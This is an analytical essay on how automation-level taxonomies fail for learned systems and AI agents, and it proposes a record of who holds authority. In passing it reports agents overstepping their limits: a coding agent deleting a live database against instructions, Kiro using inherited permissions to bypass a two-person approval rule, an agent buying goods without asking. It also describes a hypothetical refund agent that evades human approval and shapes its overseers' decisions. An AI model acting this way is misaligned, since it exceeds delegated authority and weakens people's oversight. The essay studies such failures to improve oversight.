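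She may also have to answer for changes she didn't ask for. The online bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its Meta ads that nobody at the company had made, as Rijo reports in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (2026). An account update had switched on one of Meta's AI features. According to the news outlet Adweek, Meta's new terms make advertisers "solely responsible" for what its AI creates or changes in their ads, even if Meta turned the feature on. Rijo's publication could not check this reading against Meta's preview of the terms.

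In September 2026, the Frankfurt Regional Court ordered Meta to stop distributing Facebook and Instagram ads in which fraudsters impersonated the financial education brand Finanzfluss (Rijo, 2026, *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*). Meta argued that it was a neutral host and that users were responsible for the content, targeting and placement of ads. The court held that Meta controls what people see through the auction and the feed's algorithms, so it could not use the Digital Services Act's exemption for hosts. The judgment is not final.

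## Where do the taxonomies fail for systems that learn?

The ten-level scale and the four-function model date from a time when people wrote most of the rules machines followed. Anyone who wanted to know why the experimental arm let go of a nut could look up the force threshold the operator had set. The models that predict whether a woman will click on a boot ad contain no such rule, because engineers trained them on data. Both taxonomies can still be applied to a learned system, but they leave out more of what determines its behaviour than they did for the arm.

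### When analysis and decision merge

The content moderation software separated analysis from decision. A classifier scored the cook's post at 0.85, and the software removed it because that score exceeded a separate threshold of 0.8.

An engineer can get the same result without a threshold by training a model to output "remove" or "keep" directly, with a penalty of four points for every wrongful removal and one point for every missed violation. Suppose the training data include 100 posts much like the cook's, and 85 of them broke the rules. Removing them all brings a penalty of 60 points, for 15 wrongful removals, while keeping them all brings a penalty of 85, so training pushes the model towards removal. If each wrongful removal carried nine points instead, the penalty for removing them all would be 135, and the model would learn to keep them.

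After training, the running system need not contain the penalties or an estimate of the probability. A manager who wants to be more lenient has no setting to change and must ask the engineers to retrain the model. A reviewer who disagrees with a removal can't tell whether the model misread the caption or the engineer set the penalty for wrongful removals too low. An estimate would let her apply her own values, but the system may not produce one.

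The value judgement is even harder to find when a model learns by copying people. Suppose the payments company trains software on five years of the manager's choices. If she tended to pay suppliers who phoned to complain, and the data include call records, the software will probably favour those suppliers too. Nobody wrote a rule that complaints should count, and the manager may not know that they influenced her.

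Many learned systems do keep the stages separate. SCHUFA's credit scores and Meta's estimated action rates are estimates that feed into a separate choice, and the four-function model describes them about as well as it describes older software. Outsiders can also work out a merged model's implied threshold by testing it. If it removes posts from a group in which 85 per cent break the rules and keeps posts from a group in which 75 per cent do, its threshold is probably between those figures. But people have to label the posts first, and those who disagree about what counts as a threat will arrive at different thresholds.

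### Choices made during training

The engineer's penalties had their effect before the cook wrote her post. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) sorts the decisions in a computer system by when they become fixed. Designers decide the structure, programmers write the code, and then someone or something sets the policy, which determines the action for each situation. The running system only applies the policy to each case. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are part of the policy.

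One of Tan's examples is a model that chooses which data to delete from a computer's fast memory. The model has what Tan calls occupancy, because it makes each of these choices, but it can't change its own weights. People hold revision authority, which is the power to change how a system decides. A level of automation describes occupancy, because it records what the operator and the computer each do when a case comes up.

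During training there is no case for an operator to approve or veto. Suppose an engineer at the insurance company trains two versions of the claims software, and each gets 94 per cent of the test claims right. One refuses 10 per cent of claims for water damage and the other refuses 20 per cent. She releases the second because it is cheaper to run. If 2,000 such claims arrive next year, the software will recommend refusing 400 of them instead of 200. She made her choice before anyone had filed those claims, and if she never looked at water damage separately, she didn't know it would have this effect.

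People who write rules also decide in advance. The trader who chose to sell at 9 per cent of volume set the pace of the sale without foreseeing it. But the trader could have read the rule and noticed that it had no minimum price or duration, whereas the engineer can't find a model's refusal rate by reading its weights. Tan draws a similar contrast between a hand-written rule, which an engineer can read and patch, and a neural network, whose choices can't be explained as directly.

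The ten-level scale can cover part of this if the engineer counts as the operator and the release of a new version counts as the decision. If training software tries a thousand versions and recommends one for a committee to approve, the release is at level 5. If the software releases the best version by itself and then notifies the committee, the release is at level 7. Rating the release separately is useful, but approving a release is a weaker check than approving a single claim, because the committee approves the handling of thousands of future claims at once and sees only averages.

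Self-driving cars show how much the two ratings can differ. As Tan describes it, a car on the road does not revise its driving policy. The company behind it collects reports from the fleet, retrains the driving software, tests it in simulation and sends out updates. The car's automation level can stay the same for years while the company changes how the car drives.

### Retraining without a change of level

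Financial regulators have noticed a version of this problem. EU investment firms have to test a trading algorithm again after every material change. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA warned that a series of small recalibrations could add up to a material change in a model's output without anyone testing it. ESMA also called it good practice to consider a new test after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component.

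Suppose a market maker recalibrates its model every month and counts any change of less than 5 per cent in the average order size as minor. If each recalibration raises the average by 4 per cent, no single change leads to a test. After a year the orders are about 60 per cent larger, since

1.04¹² ≈ 1.60

The system stayed at level 7 all year, and its automation profile never changed. The firm could catch the problem by comparing each version with the last one it tested. The second recalibration would then bring the total change to about 8 per cent and trigger a new test.

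Behaviour can also drift without retraining. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents. In one, an agent built on the language model Claude ran a vending business. Over three weeks, people talked it into giving goods away and setting prices at zero, until the business went broke. Someone who saw its first day of trading and agreed to let it set prices would have had a poor idea of what it would do in the third week.

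Sometimes the environment changes while the system stays fixed. Tan mentions learned indexes, models that predict where a database keeps a record. They work very well while the data stay the same, but when people add records, the models slow down or need retraining, which takes a lot of computation.

The level is still correct, because a system that needs approval for each action is at level 5 whatever it recommends. A company can record the level alongside the software version and review both after retraining. Gradual change is harder to handle this way. A reviewer who must approve each recommendation could notice that refusals are rising, but she probably compares this week with last week, and a rise of 4 per cent a month is easy to miss.

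### One agent run at several levels

AI agents add another difficulty, because they decide what steps a job requires. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic defines agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". An agent's user may supply only the goal, whereas the operator of the undersea arm also supplied the options and the rule for choosing between them.

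Suppose the finance director tells an agent to make sure the company can pay wages on Friday, and asks the manager to supervise it.

| What happens | Level, 1978 wording |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the bank balance and the unpaid invoices, then reports what it read | 7 |
| It lists three ways to find the money: pay suppliers late, use the overdraft or chase customers who owe money. The manager picks the customers | 2 |
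| It writes to twelve customers and sends the messages after she approves them | 5 |
| A customer who owes £10,000 offers to pay half now if the company forgets the rest. The agent accepts and tells her afterwards | 7 |

No single level describes this run. Averaging the levels would be meaningless because they are only ranked. Using the highest level would be misleading because level 7 covers both reading a bank balance and giving up £5,000. The agent also drew up the list of options, which didn't include postponing the directors' bonuses, and the manager may not have thought of that herself.

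Wang and colleagues describe a real run that changed level in this way. A journalist asked Operator, OpenAI's agent, to find cheap eggs near him. It could have listed shops and left the choice to him, but it bought a dozen eggs for about $31 and charged them to his card.

Sheridan and Verplank intended each step to be rated separately, which works well for describing a run afterwards but less well for planning one. A designer who gives the valve a level knows that the arm will either close it or leave it open. But as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, a coding agent can select commands as its task unfolds, so nobody has a complete list of the actions that will need a level. The designer has to assign levels to kinds of action instead, and a kind such as "send a message" covers both asking a customer to pay and telling them they don't have to.

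### How closely do people supervise agents?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people's supervision of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, varied with their experience. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

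Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. If so, a higher level of automation doesn't necessarily mean they pay less attention. But watching lets them veto an action only if they can react in time. Wang and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

The agent can also hand control back to the user. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and 35 per cent of its stops were to offer the user a choice of approaches. Anthropic had Claude classify these stops, so the percentage is approximate. When the agent offers a choice, the user selects the approach, but the agent has already chosen which options to present and when to ask. Between stops, it also settles other matters without presenting them to the user as choices.

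Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests for permission to take individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. The 97 per cent approval rate is as ambiguous as any low override rate, because most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. The rejection rate for plans is better evidence that people used their authority, and a plan usually settles more than a single command does.

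Anthropic ran the kind of test that the insurance company could use on its reviewers. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, it planted one clearly dangerous command among the permission requests in each session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after fifty or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers would, and Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing most requests with an automated check that it had built. Still, the drop suggests that the same right of approval can give a person much less real authority after many requests.

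Writing rules in advance may not solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people write rules that allowed some of an AI agent's actions, blocked others and required their approval for the rest. The agent's work included seven actions that went beyond its task.

| What happened to the overreaching actions | Number |
|---|---|
| The rules blocked them | 31 |
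| The rules let them through | 15 |
| The person refused them | 66 |
| The person approved them | 133 |

Sixty per cent of the overreaching actions went ahead. A person had approved 133 of these 148 actions, or 89.9 per cent. In the study's two other arrangements, people approved 40 and 46 per cent of the same kinds of action. People may have trusted their rules to catch the worst cases, but the counts alone can't establish that.

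Much of people's control comes after the agent has acted. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted the agent only 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of the time but pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts, for instance by asking for a correction. The ten-level scale would treat a correction as a new decision. That makes sense for a valve, because the pressure has changed by the time the operator corrects the setting, but a developer who can undo a change to her code loses little by correcting it afterwards. The scale also doesn't cover planning a job together, one of four forms of oversight that *Let the Agent Do It?* cites from interviews with developers. The others are setting limits beforehand, monitoring the work and reviewing it afterwards.

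### When a system changes the data it learns from

The four functions run from gathering information to taking action, and they leave out the action's effect on the information. A learned system's actions can affect its later training data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this performative prediction, in a paper of that name. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges him more interest, which makes him more likely to default.

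Suppose 10 per cent of a lender's customers would default if it charged them nothing extra for risk. The lender sets the extra charge according to its model's prediction, and each percentage point of predicted default adds half a point to actual default. If x is the predicted rate, the actual rate, in per cent, is

10 + 0.5x

After each round of loans, the lender retrains the model on the results.

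| Round | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

At 20 per cent the model is exactly right, and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions. In this example, the response must be less than one point for each predicted point. If it were 1.2 points, the predictions would keep climbing.

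The lender's own charges cause half of the defaults in the final round, but rating its loan decisions individually would not reveal this. A manager could approve every loan at level 5, check the predictions against the results and conclude that the model was excellent.

Older systems have feedback too. A thermostat warms the air it measures, and a controller who turns an aircraft changes what her radar shows next. But the thermostat's rule stays the same, and the controller sees the effect of her instruction within minutes. The lender's feedback takes a round of loans to appear and then changes the model. A designer who knows about this feedback can add a check. The lender could waive the extra charge for one randomly chosen customer in a hundred. About 10 per cent of those customers would default, which would show how much the charge was adding to the default rate. The four-function model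 allows this check, but nothing in it would lead a designer to add it.

Feedback can also reduce a reviewer's authority. The insurance reviewer read only 60 of every 600 claims and approved the rest unread. If the company retrains its software on her approvals, the new version will appear to have learned her judgement, but at least nine-tenths of the examples will be the software's own earlier recommendations, recorded as her decisions. If a year of reading the software's summaries also leads her to assess claims the way it does, even her decisions on the 60 she reads will be weaker evidence of what she would have decided alone.

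### What a level permits and what a system does

A level of autonomy usually describes what someone has allowed a system to do, which may differ from what it does. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) places grammar checkers at the "support" level, where the software suggests corrections and the user decides, but notes that many now correct text without the user's approval. One could give these checkers a higher rating, but a company that relied on the old one would wrongly believe that its employees approved each correction.

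In July 2026, AI agents acted well beyond their permissions during an OpenAI evaluation, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises a report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

In 261 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues analysed, an agent did more, or reached further, than the user understood she had delegated. In 170 of these, the user was directing the work or taking part in each step, so an agent can overreach even at a low level of autonomy. The counts cover only publicly reported incidents, so they don't show how often agents overreach or whether closer supervision makes it rarer. Wang and colleagues also found that reports seldom record details such as approval requirements consistently, which often makes it impossible to compare what an agent did with the level of autonomy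 its user had chosen.

Where something enforces a system's level, it is reasonable to treat the level as a specification and a violation as a fault in the system, not in the taxonomy. If the undersea arm gets no power until the operator presses "approve", it really is at level 5. Similarly, payments software without access to the bank account can't pay anyone. Agents, however, often have broad access and only verbal instructions about how to use it. A company founder repeatedly told a coding agent from the software company Replit to make no changes, and it deleted his live database anyway. The agent had the access of a system at level 7, although its level on paper was low.

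A system can also gain access without anyone deciding to grant it. When an engineer at Amazon assigned the company's agent Kiro to fix a bug, the agent inherited the engineer's elevated permissions. These let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

### How far does adaptive automation answer these problems?

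In the taxonomies' defense, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens never required a level to stay fixed. Their paper allowed for adaptive automation, in which the level changes with the situation, so a controller might get more help when traffic is heavy. Mica Endsley, who ran the 1999 experiment on levels with Kaber, also says in her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, that the level for a given task "can shift over time as needs dictate".

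People who build learned systems already use levels this way. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an AI model, rates how far AI carried out eleven kinds of task in the developers' own research. Running experiments was at level 4 on the paper's scale, where AI plans and carries out work within objectives that people set. Designing the model's architecture was at level 2, where people specify the procedure. A single rating for the whole project would have hidden this difference.

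Many developers may also want the level of supervision to vary. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened. The sample is small, but the answers fit the approval figures from Claude Code, where people examined plans more closely than commands.

Adaptive automation handles the problem of the agent run fairly well. The manager could let the agent read the accounts freely, require approval for messages and forbid it to forgive debts. Adaptive automation also helps with retraining, if the company lowers the level of automation after each new version until staff have tested it. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) similarly proposes adjusting autonomy for each of an agent's skills. The agent needs evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation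 to gain autonomy, and loses it automatically if the quality of its work falls.

But no schedule of automation levels covers the penalties chosen during training or the lender's effect on its own data, because an operator cannot take over either one while the system runs. A manager who took back every decision would still start with a model whose recommendations reflected both.

When levels can change, someone or something must also decide when to change them. In *The Digital Apprentice*, a person decides when to raise autonomy and the system decides when to lower it. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions, and the software returns to manual approvals after the classifier blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic chose those numbers, and a user who never reaches them may not know they exist. In the payments office, a rule might send the manager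 every message to a customer but no settlement below £6,000. She would then approve the wording of twelve e-mails but have no say over the £5,000 the company gave up.

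## Do newer schemes show who holds authority?

Several newer schemes specify authority or human control directly, so readers don't have to infer them from how much a machine does. *Towards a Dynamic Balance between Humans and Automation* (Flemisch et al., 2012) separates authority, ability, responsibility and control, which can belong to different parties. For example, if the undersea vehicle loses its link during a veto window, the system stays at level 6 and the operator still has the authority to keep the valve open, but she has lost the ability to do so. The computer controls the arm, and she may be responsible for a shutdown that she couldn't prevent.

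### Automation and human control

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions. Shneiderman objects that the ten-level scale puts them at opposite ends of one line, which suggests that a designer can increase one only by reducing the other. Surgical robots are a counterexample, because their automation helps surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach organs. A piano offers high control and little automation, an airbag offers the reverse, and a mousetrap is low on both.

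Shneiderman also thinks the four-function model implies that full automation is the goal. This is unfair to Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who advised moderate automation for risky decisions that a person might have to take over. But treating automation and human control as separate dimensions does help with the payments office. Software that enters the payments a manager has chosen is highly automated and doesn't reduce her control.

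The scheme is less clear about whose control it measures. Shneiderman rates land mines, like mousetraps, low on both dimensions. Someone chooses where to bury a mine, though nobody controls it afterwards. In the payments office, the finance director has a lot of control over software that minimises late fees, while the manager who approves its list without reading it has little. A single rating for human control would be wrong for one of them.

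Control also depends on what people know. Shneiderman blames excessive automation for the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers believed that an automatic system called MCAS could not fail. The pilots had a manual override, but it gave them little real authority because the manual didn't describe MCAS and nobody had trained them to switch to the override.

### Authority in European aviation

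The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems partly by authority. It grades the authority the system receives, so a reader has to infer how much the user keeps.

At Level 1, the system helps a user such as a pilot or controller, who makes every decision and carries it out. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions, but the user oversees it and can override it at any time. EASA calls this a partial release of authority. At Level 3, the system has full authority to make and carry out decisions, either with a person monitoring it remotely (3A) or with no user involved (3B).

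Level 3 differs from Level 2 in authority, but Level 2 differs from Level 1 mostly in who carries out the decision. A system that only carries out a controller's choices would be at Level 2, although she still makes every decision. Level 2 also includes systems that decide by themselves under her oversight. The classification therefore puts taking over a task and taking over real authority on the same level.

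EASA says the user remains accountable throughout Level 2, even though she has given up part of her authority. It accepts that Level 3 will require new thinking about accountability.

The latest edition of the guidance, a draft that EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, extends it to Level 3. The draft keeps the distinction between partial and full authority, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about it. The draft also allows "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring in place of a human. This system can stop the one it monitors, but somebody still has to decide when it should.

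### Schemes for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan the work and call on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the planning and the work, edit what the agent does and take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Give advice and ask for changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
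| 4 | Approver | Approve important actions, choose beforehand which ones need approval, and help if the agent gets stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Read the agent's logs and press an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's ability, so a developer can have a capable agent ask before every action or let a simple one run unattended. They illustrate this with the same agent handling the same request for a report at each level of autonomy. At level 3, it might ask the user what she wants from the report. At level 4, it picks a format and asks her to confirm. She can say no at both levels, but at level 3 she also helps decide what the options are.

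The off switch at level 5 is a crude veto because it stops all of the agent's work. A user may well let one bad job finish rather than stop 500 sensible ones along with it.

It can also be unclear who the user is. Feng and colleagues define the user as the person or AI agent that makes the initial request. By this definition, a customer who asks a shop's AI agent for a refund is the user, although the shop's employees, not the customer, can approve or stop the payment.

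They also propose a test for finding an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it succeeds, it is at level 5. If it fails, a user joins in, at first only to approve or reject, and gives more help in each round until the agent succeeds. This test could confuse authority with competence. An agent allowed to spend money without approval would fail the first round and be placed at a lower level if it often spent the money badly.

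Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, avoid this confusion by giving an agent two ratings. They work at ExxonMobil, and their scheme is for companies deciding how to deploy agents. Capability runs from C1, for a model that returns a result when called, to C5, for a system that could run a whole operation. Permission runs from A1 to A5:

- **A1:** the agent does a small task when a person calls on it.
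- **A2:** it gives advice, and people do everything else.
- **A3:** it acts under supervision.
- **A4:** it pursues a goal within limits that people set beforehand, and nobody approves its individual actions.
- **A5:** it runs under a policy, and the organisation that delegated the authority is accountable.

An agent's capability level limits its permission level, so an agent at C4 can't go above A4. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and lower the permission level until it is. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

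One of ExxonMobil's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out a whole repair (C4), but the company allows it only A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems use. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can complete tasks (C3) but only gives advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

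These ratings stop a company from assuming that a more capable agent should have more authority. But A3 includes both agents that need approval for each action and agents that act without approval if people can reverse the action or limit the damage. That difference can matter a lot when the operator is on the telephone, as with the undersea valve.

People who use AI also seem to separate how much it does from how much say it has. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI. Each person judged one task from each of nine areas of life, out of 45 tasks in total, which produced 2,601 judgements. The amount of a task people wanted AI to do, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), averaged 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support.

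Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted AI to do more of a task if they trusted it more or wanted it to take more of a lead. How much collaboration people thought the task needed made no clear difference once the researchers had accounted for the other factors. They therefore distinguish execution (how much of the task the AI performs), collaboration (how far the person stays involved) and leadership (how far the AI directs the work).

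They add authority, meaning whether a person can still approve, review or override important actions. One participant, for example, wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but ask before confirming it. The evidence for this is weaker, because the survey had no separate question about authority. Participants explicitly reserved a review, an approval or the final decision for a person in only 8.8 per cent of the 2,156 usable written answers. The others may have taken their authority for granted or not cared about it.

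*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation to include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. It also considers software that delegates to people, as when a ride-hailing company's system assigns jobs to drivers and sets their performance targets. This resembles the payments office when software chose the invoices and a clerk typed in the payments.

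They warn about long chains of delegation. Everyone who accepts an authority has a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they follow without questioning, much like Simon's area of acceptance. If one agent passes a job to a second, and the second to a third, they can pass along a small misunderstanding because no single instruction looks wrong enough to refuse.

Accountability is harder to transfer to software than authority is. An agent can produce an explanation of what it did, but a regulator can't usefully fine it. The company that deployed the agent will usually still be accountable for its actions, as EU investment firms are for the algorithms they buy.

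### Coding a refund agent

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refund claims under a written policy. It pays refunds under $50 by itself and tells an employee afterwards. For larger refunds, it proposes an amount and pays it if the employee approves. Every month it reports on the claims and recommends changes to the policy, and the head of customer service decides which to adopt.

| Scheme | Refunds under $50 | Larger refunds | Changes to the policy |
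|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-level scale, 1978 wording | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Four-function model | High for all four functions | Moderate for the decision, high for the rest | High for acquisition and analysis, moderate for the decision, low for action |
| User's role | Level 4, approver | Level 4, approver | No separate level |
| Permission | A3 or A4 | A3 | A2 |
| Execution, collaboration, leadership and authority | The agent executes, leads and has authority, with no collaboration | The agent executes and leads, with some collaboration, and the employee has authority | The agent drafts, both contribute, and the head of customer service leads and has authority |

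The user's role is level 4 for refunds of any size because an approver can decide beforehand which actions need her approval. Permission for small refunds is A3 if the shop thinks the $50 limit adequately contains the damage from mistakes, and A4 if it doesn't. The last row is the most informative because it lists who has authority over each kind of decision.

But every row covers only the refunds the agent proposes. Suppose 200 customers each request a refund of $50 or more in a month. The agent proposes 120 refunds and refuses the other 80 requests. The employee may read all 120 proposals carefully, but she has no part in the 80 refusals because she never sees them.

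The agent can also bypass the employee by changing the offer. If a customer wants $60 for a broken lamp, the agent can immediately offer him $49. He may accept because he wants the matter settled, and the agent then pays a small refund by itself on a claim that should have gone to the employee.

The monthly report can give the agent more authority. Suppose it shows that the employee approved 97 per cent of proposals between $50 and $100, and recommends raising the limit to $100. The head of customer service has the right to refuse but agrees, relying on figures that the agent selected. A high approval rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate. Refunds in this range then move from level 5 to level 7 on the ten-level scale. Policy changes are still coded at level 3, although this one removed the employee's right to approve those refunds.

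*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* offers a partial remedy by mapping each activity to whoever performs it and whoever can authorise the resulting decisions. It also treats changing an authorisation rule as an action that someone must have authority over. Such a map would show that the head of customer service can raise the limit. But the agent shapes her decision by choosing the evidence in its report, so the map should also show who supplies the evidence for a change.

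### What a record of authority would need

These gaps suggest six questions that a record of authority should answer for each important kind of decision, including refusals and changes to the rules. The table shows how the shop might answer them for large refunds, and how to check each answer.

| Question | The shop's answer | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective? | The head of customer service | Ask the engineers what they trained or instructed the agent to maximise |
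| Who forms the option set? | The written policy | Look at a sample of claims for remedies that the agent never offered or proposed |
| Who chooses? | The employee | Plant some wrong proposals and count how many she rejects |
| Who can stop an action in time? | The employee | Order a stop during a test and see whether the money still leaves |
| Who can change or withdraw the system? | The head of customer service | Find out who made the last change and who had to agree to it |
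| Who answers for it? | The shop | See who dealt with the last complaint and whether they could put things right |

The objective needs its own entry because it can conflict with the policy. The head of customer service may want fair refunds, while the engineers have trained the agent to close claims quickly. That would explain the $49 offers, which an auditor could miss by checking only who approved the large refunds.

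For the fourth question, the record should give the length of the veto window and what happens if nobody responds. A label such as "human in the loop" is not enough, because Van Tuijn and colleagues use it even for a level at which the system goes ahead with its own proposal when the operator's time runs out.

Someone outside the company may have the power to change a system. If the shop rents its agent from a supplier, the supplier may be able to replace the underlying model overnight. The head of customer service can withdraw the agent but can't keep the old version, so the record should name the supplier too. The record also needs a date and a software version.

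### Are the answers worth anything?

One objection is that the shop would fill in the record itself and would name the person with the right to decide, even if that person doesn't decide in practice. Trading firms and social media platforms can already classify similar arrangements differently in their official reports.

Outside testing would help. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and an independent body would run its own tests before issuing a certificate. The tests could show that the refund agent waits for approval before it pays $50 or more. They would show much less about whether the shop's employee reads the proposals, because she isn't part of the agent.

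A certificate would also lapse if the agent's model, instructions, tools or surroundings changed. If the refund policy is part of the agent's instructions, the shop would need a renewal after every monthly revision. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates, but even a one-number change, such as raising the limit from $50 to $100, would remove the need for a person to approve refunds between those amounts.

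Another approach is to measure what agents do. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) criticise existing classifications for relying on subjective judgement and propose a continuous score for autonomy. They tried it in a simulation of a beer supply chain and found only a weak link between autonomy and costs. More autonomy helped companies further up the chain and harmed those nearer the customer. A measured score may be harder to manipulate than a level that a company gives itself, but Trumpler and colleagues distinguish autonomy, which is how independently an agent makes decisions, from authority, which determines which decisions it is permitted to make. Even an accurate autonomy score wouldn't identify who had given the refund agent its permission.

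Automatic logs are more useful for that. According to Zheng and colleagues, ExxonMobil's data system passes the requester's identity along with each request to the tool that acts on it, and nobody can alter the log afterwards. A similar log in the shop could show who changed the limit, which proposals the employee opened and how long she spent on each. It couldn't show what she was thinking, so planting mistakes would still be worthwhile.

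The complaint that the answers are merely formal matters more for some questions than for others. Law and contract largely determine who answers for a refund, so a formal answer is mostly what a customer needs. But who chooses, and who can stop a payment in time, depends on everyday practice, and a job description is poor evidence of that. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* gives a stricter standard, under which approval counts only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation. An auditor could start by checking whether the employee's screen shows the customer's message or only the agent's summary of it.

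Even a false entry can be useful if someone can check it against the logs. If the record lists the employee as the person who chose 120 refunds, but the log shows that she opened nine of the claims, the auditor has a specific discrepancy and knows whom to ask about it. An entry of "level 5" would be correct whether she had opened nine claims or all 120.

The record would take more work than a single number, and companies may not keep it up. Zheng and colleagues limited the number of levels in their scheme partly because people may ignore an overly complicated framework or apply it inconsistently. The shop could reasonably keep a full record for refunds, refusals and changes to the limit, and skip it for the wording of the agent's e-mails.
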